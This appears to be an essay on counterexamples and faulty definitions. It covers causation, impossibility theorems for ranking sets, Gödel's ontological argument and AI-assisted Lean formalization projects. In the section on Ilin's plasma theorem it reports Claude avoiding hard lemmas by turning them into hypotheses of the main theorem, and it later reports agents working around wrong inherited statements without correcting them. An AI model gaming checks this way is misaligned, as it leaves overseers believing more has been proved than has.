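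In another story about the bodyguard, the assassin poisons the coffee *only because* the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote counts as a cause of the target's survival under all three definitions, since with the poison in the coffee he would have died without it. That seems wrong, because without the bodyguard there would have been no poison. Halpern again appeals to normality, arguing that a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story. A follower of Weatherson could instead keep the simple definition, accept that the antidote was a cause, and use normality to explain why people are reluctant to agree.

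A good reply to this is that people want a definition of causation partly for assigning responsibility, and a court can't easily tell a defendant that he caused a death in a sense that no juror recognizes. It is also hard to say how simple or significant a notion is. Weatherson borrows the idea of *naturalness* from the philosopher David Lewis, who suggests treating it as basic, but that gives no procedure for comparing two definitions. The move from the 2005 definition to the 2015 one didn't require such a comparison, because the simpler definition also handled more of the stories.

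The philosopher Moti Mizrahi makes the related point that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that intuitive judgements about cases are a good guide to the truth. For causation, we should add the assumption that the model represents the story correctly, which Halpern gave up in the ranch example.

Enumeration makes Weatherson's objection more pressing. Most of the cases a program finds will be strange rules with no familiar story, and people will have weak intuitions about them or none. Adjusting a definition to fit people's answer to each one would probably produce a long list of special clauses, so simplicity should count for more when intuitions are this weak.

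A program can also look for general faults, which count for more than a clash with one intuition under Weatherson's second test. He says prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, would be a bad definition of a *good* decision even if it matched our intuitions more often than its rivals, because its advice changes with the description of the options. Similarly, in Livengood's election, an extra name on the ballot turns two votes into causes, and we can object to that without having an opinion about who caused the victory. A program could search for more faults like this by adding an option that nobody takes to each model and checking whether any verdict changes. Somebody would still have to decide which additions shouldn't change the verdict, since Halpern wants the extra variables in the ranch example to change it.

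## Two axiom systems that machines found inconsistent

Someone has to judge who caused what in a story before using it to reject a definition of causation, but rejecting a set of axioms because it leads to a contradiction requires no such judgement. Programs have derived contradictions from two sets of axioms that experts had taken seriously. One set describes how to make decisions without probabilities, and the other belongs to a proof that God exists.

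### Ranking boxes of prizes

Economists say an agent faces *complete uncertainty* when it knows which outcomes an action might have but not how likely they are. One way to model this is to treat each action as the set of its possible outcomes. The agent already ranks the individual outcomes and has to extend that ranking to sets. Voters face the same problem when they compare two elections that might end in ties between different candidates.

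Suppose some prizes are numbered from best to worst, starting at 1, and {2, 5} is a sealed box that contains either prize 2 or prize 5. Even simple comparisons depend on the agent's attitude. A pessimist who considers only the worst case finds {1, 2} no better than {2}, while an optimist finds it as good as {1}. Comparisons also depend on what the sets represent. If the agent received everything in the box, {1, 2} could be better than either {1} or {2}. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes six possible rankings of {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, each of which makes sense under some interpretation.

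For sealed boxes, two axioms seem reasonable.

- **Dominance.** Adding a possible prize that is better than everything in the box makes the box better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the box worse.
- **Independence.** If one box is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse the order, although it may produce a tie.

In 1984, Kannai and Peleg proved that with six or more prizes, no ranking of all the boxes satisfies both axioms. The ranking may contain ties, but it must be transitive and compare every pair of boxes. Below, > means "better than" and ≥ means "at least as good as".

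The proof first shows that only the best and worst prizes in a box matter. For example, {4, 5, 6} > {6} by dominance, and adding 3 to both gives {3, 4, 5, 6} ≥ {3, 6}. Also by dominance, {3} > {3, 4, 5}, and adding 6 to both gives {3, 6} ≥ {3, 4, 5, 6}. So {3, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6} are equally good, and in general we can add or remove prizes in the middle without changing a box's rank. The next step compares {3} with {2, 5}.

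1. Suppose {3} > {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both gives {3, 6} ≥ {2, 5, 6}. We can fill in the middle prizes to get {3, 4, 5, 6} ≥ {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second box is the first with a better prize added, so this contradicts dominance.
2. Therefore {2, 5} ≥ {3}. By dominance, {3} > {3, 4} > {4}, so {2, 5} > {4}.
3. Adding 1 to both gives {1, 2, 5} ≥ {1, 4}, and filling in the middle gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} ≥ {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first box is the second with a worse prize added, which contradicts dominance again.

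Five prizes are too few for this argument, which needs one prize above 2 and another below 5. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Choice Theory* (Geist, 2010) gives a solver-found ranking for five prizes that satisfies both axioms. But it ranks every box that might contain the worst prize below every box that can't, so even a box certain to contain prize 4 ranks above one that contains either prize 1 or prize 5.

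### A million combinations of axioms

The 63 possible boxes for six prizes can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways, which is too many to check one by one. Geist first tried a first-order theorem prover, which was not very effective. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) describes the method that worked, which extends one that Tang and Lin had used for Arrow's theorem about voting. It uses a true-or-false variable for each statement of the form "box A is at least as good as box B" or "prize x is at least as good as prize y", for a total of 63² + 6² = 4,005 variables. A program then writes out every instance of each axiom, such as "if {3} > {2, 5}, then {3, 6} ≥ {2, 5, 6}". A satisfiability solver found in about five seconds that no assignment satisfies all the instances.

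If no ranking satisfies both axioms for six prizes, none does for seven or more, although a model finder's failure at one size usually leaves larger structures possible. Suppose a ranking for seven prizes satisfied both axioms. We could remove one prize and ignore every box that might contain it. This would leave a ranking of all the boxes for six prizes, and it would still satisfy the axioms, because a claim about all boxes stays true when there are fewer boxes. The same argument, repeated, covers any larger number of prizes.

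This reasoning can fail for an axiom that claims something exists. For example, "There are at least three prizes" may become false when we remove one. But Geist and Endriss proved that the reasoning still works if the axiom claims only that a suitable prize exists *in a given box*, since removing that prize also removes the box. Their result covers all 20 axioms they took from the literature, whereas Tang and Lin had to prove a new lemma for each theorem. Geist and Endriss couldn't express one other well-known axiom in their formal language.

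Twenty axioms can be combined in about a million ways, and testing each combination with one to eight prizes makes about 8.4 million problems. At one second per problem, this would take about 100 days. The program saved time by skipping problems whose answers it could infer, since any set containing contradictory axioms is inconsistent, and any subset of a consistent set is consistent. The search took about a day and found 312,432 inconsistent combinations. Geist and Endriss reduced these to 84 theorems in which every axiom and every prize is necessary for the contradiction.

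The 84 theorems include the Kannai–Peleg theorem. Another is just the result that an agent can't both prefer and avoid uncertainty, which was obvious from the axioms. Many are variations on known results or follow from other theorems on the list, and people had to pick out the interesting ones.

### A rule that broke one of its own axioms

One theorem concerns a published result about the *min-max rule*, which ranks boxes by their worst prize and breaks ties by their best. In *Choice under complete uncertainty*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) claimed that this rule is the only one that satisfies independence and the following three axioms.

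- **Simple dominance.** This is dominance for boxes with one or two prizes, so {3} > {3, 4} > {4}.
- **Simple uncertainty aversion.** A middling prize for certain is better than a box with a better or a worse prize, so {2} > {1, 3}.
- **Simple top monotonicity.** Improving the better of two possible prizes improves the box, so {1, 4} > {2, 4}.

Four prizes are enough for a contradiction.

1. By uncertainty aversion, {2} > {1, 3}. Adding 4 to both gives {2, 4} ≥ {1, 3, 4}.
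2. By simple dominance, {3, 4} > {4}. Adding 1 to both gives {1, 3, 4} ≥ {1, 4}.
3. By top monotonicity, {1, 4} > {2, 4}.

So {2, 4} is better than itself. The min-max rule can't satisfy all four axioms because nothing can.

A person, not a program, found the error in the published result. *A Note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's “Choice Under Complete Uncertainty”* (Arlegi, 2002) gave a counterexample showing that the min-max rule and its mirror image, the max-min rule, each violate independence, one of the axioms that were supposed to characterize them. The first line of the proof above suggests an example. The min-max rule prefers {2} to {1, 3} because the worst prize in the second box is worse. When we add prize 4 to both, the worst prizes are equal, so the rule now prefers {1, 3, 4} to {2, 4}. Arlegi published the note in a journal in 2003.

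The search confirmed this correction several years later and also produced a new result. Arlegi had proved that two particular rules violate an axiom, which left open whether some other rule satisfies all four axioms. Geist and Endriss proved that no transitive ranking does, even one that leaves some boxes uncompared.

The contradiction doesn't show which axiom to drop. Geist and Endriss used their program to construct four rankings, each of which satisfies three of the axioms and violates the fourth. The table gives one comparison from each ranking.

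| Axiom violated | A comparison in the program's ranking |
|---|---|
| Simple dominance | The worst prize for certain is better than a box with prize 1 or 2 |
| Independence | The worst prize for certain is better than a box with prize 1, 3 or 4 |
| Simple uncertainty aversion | A box with prize 1 or 3 is better than prize 2 for certain |
| Simple top monotonicity | A box with prize 1 or 4 is no better than a box with prize 2 or 4 |

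The third ranking seems reasonable for an adventurous agent, while the first two look absurd. The min-max rule, like the second ranking, violates only independence, but it is far more sensible, so the second ranking doesn't show that independence must stay. A solver stops at the first ranking that meets its conditions, which may be an especially bad one.

Arlegi kept the min-max rule and as many of the original axioms as possible, and changed the rest. His new list includes uncertainty aversion, top monotonicity and *monotone consistency*, which requires that if A ≥ B, then combining the two boxes gives one at least as good as B. The search also found that this list becomes inconsistent if we add even a weak form of independence, which applies only when the new prize is worse than everything in both boxes. By uncertainty aversion, {3} > {1, 4}, so monotone consistency gives {1, 3, 4} ≥ {1,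 4}. This replaces line 2 of the proof above, and line 1 needs only the weak form of independence, so {2, 4} is again better than itself.

Keeping the rule made sense for Arlegi because the aim was to characterize it. Someone asking how an agent *should* choose could just as well reject the rule because it violates independence. One can also avoid the Kannai–Peleg impossibility without giving up either axiom. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Maly (2022) studies agents that need to rank only some of the possible sets, and asks how hard it is to decide whether a suitable ranking exists. This restriction is similar to limiting Euler's formula to certain polyhedra, and it is natural if some boxes will never be on offer.

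### Gödel's definition of an essence

The second inconsistency was in a definition. In a 1970 manuscript, the logician Kurt Gödel tried to prove that God necessarily exists. He called a being *God-like* if it has every *positive* property. He didn't define "positive", but he stated axioms for it, including these three.

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
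3. Necessary existence is positive.

To define necessary existence, he first needed the notion of an *essence*, a property of a thing that determines all its other properties. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", φ is an essence of x if

∀ψ [ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))].

In words, for every property ψ that x has, anything with φ must also have ψ. Something *necessarily exists* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

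The logician Dana Scott added a short condition when he transcribed the argument. In Scott's version, φ is an essence of x only if x also *has* φ:

φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ [ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))].

Without the condition φ(x), the axioms contradict each other.

1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing can have this *empty property*, so any claim about everything that has it is trivially true. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of every object.
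2. If an object necessarily existed, there would have to be something with each of its essences, including the empty property. That is impossible, so nothing can necessarily exist.
3. But every positive property is possible. If nothing could have some positive property, then it would trivially imply every property, including its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would be positive, which contradicts axiom 1.
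4. Necessary existence is positive by axiom 3, so by line 3 something could necessarily exist. This contradicts line 2.

(Line 2 assumes that whatever is necessary is true. The contradiction also follows without this assumption, but it takes an extra step.)

The empty property is a degenerate case, like the cylinder in Lakatos's dialogue. Scott's condition excludes it, since no object has it, and excludes only properties that nothing can have. If φ meets Gödel's definition for x but x lacks φ, then x has the property of *not having φ*. By the definition, anything with φ must also have that property, which is impossible, so nothing can have φ.

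If Gödel's definition included the words "unless nothing could have φ", it would therefore classify every case as Scott's does. That clause would look like monster-barring, whereas Scott's does not, because an essence of Socrates should obviously be a property of Socrates. In this case, a good repair differs from monster-barring in the reason for the clause, not in its logical content. I would call Gödel's original definition a misstatement, since it is hard to believe that he meant to let an object's essence be a property the object lacks.

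### Reading the machine's proof

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized Gödel's ontological argument for several programs, including the theorem prover LEO-II. LEO-II works in higher-order logic, which can express claims about all properties. This logic has no symbol for "necessarily", so they translated each of Gödel's statements into a claim about possible worlds. Their paper *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* reports that nobody had noticed the inconsistency in the axioms until LEO-II detected it in 2013.

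That is about four decades after the manuscript appeared, and the argument was popular throughout. This supports the premise that software finds such problems faster than people do, although the comparison slightly favours the software because philosophers who worked from Scott's version had no inconsistency to find. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) notes that Scott's change to the definition had preserved consistency. He made that change long before anyone knew that the original definition led to a contradiction.

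LEO-II's proof was hard to understand, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo spent a long time reconstructing it in the proof assistant Isabelle. They also improved the notation that hides the translation into possible worlds, so that people who weren't experts in theorem proving could follow the argument. Readers could see only after this work that the contradiction came from the empty property, and therefore from the definition of an essence. More recently, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) also derived a contradiction from the 1970 axioms and definitions, using a different proof assistant.

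A solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" doesn't explain why the axioms conflict, but Geist and Endriss also had a short list of axioms, all necessary for the contradiction, and the smallest number of prizes that produces it. They found that this made proofs much easier to construct by hand, and they constructed one for every theorem they discussed. They also suggest leaving out one axiom and studying which rankings become possible.

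Scott's version, by contrast, is consistent, which the model finder Nitpick proved by finding a model of its axioms. We can also construct a model by hand. Suppose there is only one possible world with one object in it, and call a property positive if the object has it. Then the object is God-like, any property it has is an essence of it, and all the axioms hold. Gödel's version has no model, but a model finder can't establish this by searching one size after another. A comment in the Lean file therefore gives "unknown" as the expected answer when Nitpick looks for a model of the 1970 axioms.

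### When everything true is necessary

In the model with only one possible world, everything true is necessarily true, because there is no other world where it could be false. In 1987 the philosopher Howard Sobel showed that the same holds in every model of Scott's axioms, a result known as *modal collapse*.

1. Let g be a God-like being. Every property of g is positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and g would have that instead. Another of Gödel's axioms says that positive properties are necessarily positive, so every God-like being must have all of g's properties. Being God-like is therefore an essence of g.
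2. Now take any true statement p, such as "it rained in Vienna today". One of g's properties is *being such that it rained in Vienna today*. By line 1, any God-like being must have this property.
3. The argument's conclusion is that there must be a God-like being. So it must have rained in Vienna today.

Modal collapse isn't a contradiction, so a consistency check can't reveal it. A philosopher who believes that everything happens by necessity could accept the collapse. Most people take it as evidence that something is wrong with the axioms, but this is a judgement, like the judgement that an agent's choice can't affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

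C. Anthony Anderson's 1990 repair keeps the part of axiom 1 that says a property and its negation can't both be positive, but allows both to be non-positive. In his version, a God-like being is one whose *necessary* properties are exactly the positive ones, and an object's essence implies exactly the properties that the object has necessarily. So g's essence doesn't imply that it rained in Vienna, because g has the property "being such that it rained" only by chance. Melvin Fitting's repair applies "positive" to the set of things that actually have a property, rather than to the property itself. If it rained today, everything belongs to the set for "being such that it rained". Any God-like being must belong to that fixed set, but this doesn't imply that it had to rain.

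These repairs are less obvious than Scott's. Each changes what a positive property or a God-like being is, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is still Gödel's argument. Changing several parts at once could also introduce new mistakes, so it makes sense to check such variants by computer, as Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo have done.

### Choosing what to change

People needed intuitions about prizes and essences only to choose a repair. In both cases, deleting any one of the assumptions used in the contradiction would restore consistency. For Gödel's original definition, a world with a single object is enough to show this.

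| Axiom deleted | What the remaining axioms allow |
|---|---|
| 1. Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both | Every property is positive |
| 2. Whatever a positive property implies is positive | The empty property is positive |
| 3. Necessary existence is positive | No object necessarily exists in Gödel's sense |

The first two deletions make "positive" meaningless, and the third removes the premise that was supposed to lead to God's necessary existence. Scott's repair avoids both problems because it keeps the axioms and changes the definition. A program like Geist and Endriss's, which only includes or omits whole axioms, would not have found this repair unless someone had first suspected the definition and added Scott's version to the list of options.

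## What provers refute in recent formalization projects

LEO-II found a contradiction in a small set of axioms that people had discussed for decades. A formalization project today contains hundreds of statements, often drafted by a language model within days, so a prover has many more chances to find a faulty one.

### 220 submissions to a prover

In March 2026, the mathematician Vasily Ilin supervised the formalization of a new theorem about the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations, which describe how the particles in a plasma (a gas of charged particles) move, collide, and produce electric and magnetic fields. Under some technical conditions, the theorem shows that a steady state, in which nothing changes over time, must have particles spread evenly through space, velocities that follow a bell curve (the *Maxwellian* distribution), no electric field, and a magnetic field that is the same everywhere.

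In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) reports that he wrote no code. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translated it into Lean. Claude could state a lemma and use it before anyone had proved it, because Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Many of these lemmas then went to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. After ten days, the project had 10,445 lines of Lean and no missing proofs.

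| Outcome | Submissions | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 50% | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 13% | 29 minutes |
| Returned with gaps | 66 | 30% | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | 7% | not given |

Aristotle proved or refuted 139 submissions, and one in five of those was false. This is only a rough guide to how often drafted statements are false. Some of the 66 submissions that came back with gaps may also have been false, and false lemmas were corrected and resubmitted, so the same lemma could appear more than once. A more careful drafter would presumably submit fewer false statements.

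A typical refutation took half an hour, while a typical attempt that neither proved nor refuted the statement took most of a working day. Ilin thinks the disproved statements were arguably more valuable than the proved ones, because disproving them revealed mistakes early.

### What a false draft looks like

Ilin mentions missing measurability conditions, claims that fail for pathological objects, and decay estimates that are false for charged particles. Invented examples show how such statements go wrong and how to repair them.

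Suppose a draft lemma states that every bounded function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an integral. A *Vitali set* is a set of numbers so scattered that no one can consistently assign it a length. The function that is 1 on a Vitali set and 0 elsewhere is bounded but has no integral. The draft is misstated and should require the function to be *measurable*, which roughly means that the set of points where it exceeds any given value has a length. This condition excludes no function that a physicist would write down.

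The next example is a mathematical mistake. Ilin's theorem assumes that f(v), the density of particles with velocity v, falls faster than any power of 1/|v| as |v| grows. The collision term contains a sum over the velocities w of all the other particles, weighted by roughly 1/|v − w|. When v is very large, these weights are about 1/|v|, so the sum falls only as fast as 1/|v|. If the density adds up to 1, the sum is about 0.1 at |v| = 10 and 0.01 at |v| = 100. A drafter might wrongly claim that the sum falls faster than any power because f does. The repaired lemma bounds the sum only by a constant times 1/(1 + |v|). That is enough for the proof, because the collision term multiplies the sum by f(v) or its derivative, and the product falls fast enough.

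A prover can also show that a claim has to be an assumption. One hypothesis of Ilin's theorem is that the ratio of f's slope to f must not exceed some polynomial in |v|. Ilin notes that this doesn't follow from rapid decay. For example, exp(−e^(|v|²)) is smooth and positive and falls extremely fast, but the ratio is 2|v|e^(|v|²), which outgrows every polynomial. If someone had drafted the limit as a lemma, this counterexample could have shown them that it needed to be a hypothesis.

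People make such mistakes too. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) describes testing AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. AlphaProof searches for proofs of a statement and its negation at the same time. It disproved "embarrassingly many" of the intermediate steps he had written. He could usually see quickly which assumption he had left out.

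One step that AlphaProof proved shows how small such an assumption can be. It claims that the Riemann zeta function has an absolute value of at least 1 everywhere close to s = 1, except at s = 1 itself. The exception looks unnecessary, since the function grows without limit near 1 and has no value there. But in Lean every function has a value for every input, and 1/0 is defined as 0. If we put s = 1 into the formula behind Lean's zeta function and use that convention, we get about −0.977. Without the exception, the statement would be false in Lean. (If the value had been 0, the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false in Lean too. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function, worked out that it isn't.)

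### Hypotheses that nobody tries to refute

Claude's most persistent fault in the plasma project was avoiding hard lemmas by adding them to the main theorem's assumptions. By 4 March the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Lean accepts such a theorem because the proof is valid given the assumptions, even if one of them is the conclusion itself. Ilin repeatedly told Claude to leave such claims as unproved lemmas, and the final theorem has 12 hypotheses.

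His rule also keeps claims in lemmas, where a prover can refute them. Aristotle tried to prove or disprove the lemmas, but its task didn't require it to test assumptions. If Claude had assumed the false decay estimate from the example above, Lean would have accepted the theorem even though it applied to nothing, because no positive density satisfies that estimate.

Expert reviewers therefore suggested proving that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses. The expected steady state, which has a Maxwellian distribution and no fields, satisfies them. This shows that the hypotheses are consistent, but the announced version contained a mistake that this check couldn't detect.

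Ilin had meant to assume that the density was infinitely differentiable, but the Lean expression in the theorem required it to be *analytic*, a stronger condition meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. For example, the function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, because all its derivatives at 0 are 0 and so its Taylor series there is 0 everywhere. The theorem therefore left out many of the states it was supposed to cover. Neither Ilin nor Claude noticed the error in ten days, but Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, noticed it immediately after the announcement. He had checked only one line, so he worried about the rest.

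The Maxwellian distribution is analytic, so it would also have satisfied the faulty hypotheses. Aristotle couldn't have refuted the theorem either, because the theorem is true for analytic densities. A prover can refute a statement that claims too much, but a statement that claims too little is still true, so the prover will prove it. In the corrected version, Ilin assumes only three derivatives in velocity and two in space, which makes the theorem stronger than he originally intended.

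### A textbook of logic

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) formalized most of a textbook by Jean Gallier in more than 4,000 Lean declarations and 85,000 lines. Language models wrote most of it, but human experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

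Their system looks for counterexamples at two stages. Before other proofs rely on a declaration, it searches for a disproof or for an absurd object that fits the declaration. Later, when attempts to prove a theorem stall, it tries to prove the negation. If that succeeds, the system stops trying to prove the theorem and sends it to a review that compares the Lean version with the textbook.

One of the mistakes was in a definition. In Gallier's formal proof system, a rule allows us to conclude that everything has a property if an arbitrary object y has it. "Arbitrary" means that the proof makes no assumptions about y. This condition appears at the very end of a long definition in the textbook, and the model left it out. Without it, we can assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean still accepted the definition, because an unsound proof system can be validly defined.

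Earlier checks missed the omission, which was found when an agent repeatedly failed to prove part of a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a problem to its source, restore the condition and have the system redo the proofs that depend on it. The missing condition was as uncontroversial as the one Scott added to Gödel's definition of an essence.

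Feng and colleagues list 13 kinds of unfaithful statement, all taken from work they had accepted and later reversed. In one kind, a claim about a specific object becomes a claim that some suitable object exists. For example, "this procedure finds a proof of every valid formula" might become "every valid formula has a proof", which would be true even if the procedure never found anything. In another kind, the definition allows more objects than the proof can handle, and one of the extra objects is a counterexample.

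The last kind is an overcorrection, in which someone adds a hypothesis to exclude a counterexample and makes the theorem narrower than the textbook version. Lakatos would call this exception-barring. The system checks for this separately after each repair, which is possible because there is a textbook to compare the result with.

The project had more than 600 tracked issues, but these include missing proofs, so the total doesn't measure how often statements were false. Of the 145 formalized theorems and lemmas, 81 have complete machine-checked proofs. The paper also reports that 86% of theorems and lemmas are proved. The count of 81 includes only results whose dependencies are all proved too, which may explain the difference.

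Feng and colleagues then used the textbook to test 17 models. With access to tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Lean code that compiled for 98.5% of the items, but its code matched the experts' version for only 18.0%. The comparison is strict and may have rejected some correct versions written in a different form. Even so, compiling is weak evidence that a statement is right.

### Theorems that are too easy to prove

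Kontorovich gives an example of a statement that Lean accepts for the wrong reason. The Archimedean property says that for any positive number ε, there is a whole number N large enough that 1/N is less than ε. A direct translation into Lean can be proved by choosing N = 0, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which is less than ε. The translation needs the condition that N is positive.

Problems that ask for an answer can fail in a similar way. Suppose a competition asks for all the integers with some property. If we translate this as "there is a set S that equals the set of integers with the property", a prover can choose that very set as S. A useful translation has to name the answer, such as {1, 2, 4}. For these problems, a language model suggests about 100 answers, and AlphaProof typically disproves about 98 of them quickly, which lets it concentrate on the few statements that could be the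 right one.

A wrong definition can have the same effect on a much larger theorem. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a group of mathematicians used Lean to check a theorem of Peter Scholze's, which claims that certain algebraic objects called Ext groups are zero. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (DeDeo, 2023) quotes a participant, Johan Commelin, warning that the proof would have been immediate if the project had simply *defined* every Ext group as zero, and that this could happen through stupidity as well as malice. The extension of the natural-latents theorem that covered only a weak kind of redundancy was a milder case of the same failure.

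The project's answer was a test suite that lets users check whether the defined objects behave as they should. For Ext groups, a suitable test would use a group known to be nonzero. In ordinary algebra, Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) has two elements, so a definition that made every Ext group zero would get this group wrong.

Such tests check definitions the way the Maxwellian checked Ilin's hypotheses, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. DeDeo notes that when there are thousands of definitions, people still have to infer from such evidence what the theorem is about. In *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, Gunther, Pagano and colleagues (2022) checked a major result in set theory. They also consider the definitions the weakest link, and they wrote a separate file as an entry point for readers who want to check what the project proved.

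### Mostly misstatements

Most of the errors in these projects were misstatements introduced in translation. One exception, which Ilin mentions, is an error in a widely cited 2006 physics paper that Tooby-Smith found through formalization.

| Fault | Kind | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurability conditions | Misstatement | Refutations by Aristotle |
| Missing assumptions in the prime number project | Misstatement | Refutations by AlphaProof |
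| Wrong decay estimates for charged particles | False lemma | Refutations by Aristotle |
| Error in the 2006 physics paper | False published result | Formalization of the proof |
| Missing condition in a rule of logic | Misstatement | A stalled proof and an expert |
| Lemmas added as hypotheses | Misstatement | A mathematician reading the theorem |
| "Analytic" instead of "infinitely differentiable" | Misstatement | An expert reading the theorem |

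Ilin doesn't say how many of the 28 refutations were of each kind, so this judgement rests on examples. But it fits Kontorovich's experience, since he could usually repair a statement by adding something he had meant all along.

None of these cases led anyone to revise a concept, such as what counts as a steady state or a valid proof. This is unsurprising, because physicists and logicians had settled those concepts long before anyone wrote them in Lean. If a concept were unsettled, a prover could find the same kinds of mistakes and also a counterexample that casts doubt on the concept itself. These projects therefore provide good evidence that provers find faults quickly, but little evidence about whether finding those faults leads people to new concepts.

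### Do early mistakes correct themselves?

Kontorovich discussed these difficulties with Christian Szegedy, who leads the team behind Gauss, an AI system for formalization. Szegedy told him that it doesn't matter if the formal definitions are wrong, and asked, "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" Szegedy thinks people will find and correct a wrong statement if they use it, and that an unused one does no harm. The history of topology gives this some support. Mathematicians first studied open intervals on a line, then open balls in spaces with a distance, and finally Felix Hausdorff's open sets, which require no distance. Each version was useful before it was replaced.

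The faulty Archimedean property also fits Szegedy's account. Anyone who uses it to prove that 1/n approaches 0 needs to know that 1/n is at most 1/N whenever n is at least N. If N is 0, this fails for every positive n, so they can't complete the proof and will discover the missing condition.

The logic project is less encouraging. Feng and colleagues found that when agents inherited a wrong statement, they tended to work around it instead of correcting it. Further unfaithful statements accumulated on top of it, and by the time use exposed the problem, people had to undo the whole chain.

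Szegedy's argument is also weakest for a project's main theorem. A lemma has to support later proofs, but often nothing in the project uses the final theorem. This is why the word "analytic" remained in Ilin's final theorem. Someone might have noticed it later by trying to apply the theorem to a density that wasn't analytic, but until then people would have believed a stronger result than Lean had checked. Kontorovich doesn't share Szegedy's confidence and holds himself responsible for every formal statement, whether he or a machine translated it.

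### The complaint about unread proofs

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of which had proofs checked in Lean. They object that a model must first translate a problem into formal definitions, and may then correctly prove a trivial or irrelevant version of the problem. Mathematicians would have to spend days examining the definitions before considering the proofs. Using Euler's formula as an example, they argue that mechanical proof has no counterpart to the long human debate over what counts as a polyhedron.

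They name no manuscript in the release whose definitions were wrong. But Ilin's theorem and the logic textbook show that the danger is real even in carefully supervised projects.

DeMillo and Lipton also claim that people learn nothing from machines' failures. For interesting theorems, they expect people to keep revising the definitions, so that provers will always report failure, and the partial proofs will be too hard to read for anyone to see what went wrong. They base this partly on the program verifiers of the 1980s. Their claim fairly describes a prover that runs out of time, as Aristotle did on many of its 66 incomplete submissions, and the agent that couldn't tell a hard proof from a bad definition.

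When AlphaProof disproved one of Kontorovich's steps, he usually saw the missing assumption quickly and tried again. Even experts can find AlphaProof's proofs barely comprehensible, but a person who sees a counterexample often doesn't need to read the proof. This exchange of statements and counterexamples resembles the conversation that DeMillo and Lipton say machines have eliminated.

A refutation is useful only if the proof checker is reliable, and DeMillo and Lipton question that too. They report that in 2026 Lean accepted several invalid AI-written proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker also missed the errors. Unlike a long proof that offers no counterexample, a simple counterexample is fairly safe from such errors because a person can often check it by hand, as with N = 0.

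Their strongest point is that checking definitions takes expert attention. Gouëzel needed to read only one line to find the mistake in Ilin's theorem, but he already knew what that line meant in Lean's library. The logic textbook took experts six months, even though the correct statements were already in print. The open problems in OpenAI's release come from seventeen branches of mathematics, so checking their definitions would require experts in each.

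## Can language models find counterexamples to informal definitions?

The provers in these projects worked on statements that somebody had already written in Lean. Agent theorists often start with informal definitions or undefined terms. Garrabrant left "legitimate counterfactual consequence" undefined in his conjecture about proof length, and a definition of agency may remain a paragraph of English for months. A language model can immediately search for counterexamples to that paragraph, but no proof assistant can check the ones it proposes.

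A counterexample to a definition combines a claim about what the definition implies for some case with a claim about whether that case is an instance of the intended notion. A program can often settle the first claim when the definition is formal. If the definition is in prose, people have to judge both claims, and they can disagree about either.

### Playing the counterexample game

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one player defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

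One copy of a model then described a realistic case that the definition would misclassify. Another copy or another model revised the definition, and the two steps repeated. The revision instructions prohibited switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial, or merely listing exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald ran two versions of the game and used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge the counterexamples in both.

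| | Mixed models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternating at random | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Chains | 120, of 50 rounds each | 120, of 10 rounds each |
| Valid counterexamples in the first round | 48% | 69% |
| Valid counterexamples late in the chain | 9% in the last round | 17–30% in rounds 6 to 10 |
| Valid counterexamples overall | 21% | 36% |

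In half of the chains, the models could see all the earlier definitions and counterexamples, but this made almost no difference.

To test the judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the earlier rounds, without knowing which round each came from. The raters accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%. The published figures imply the following totals for the 300 individual ratings.

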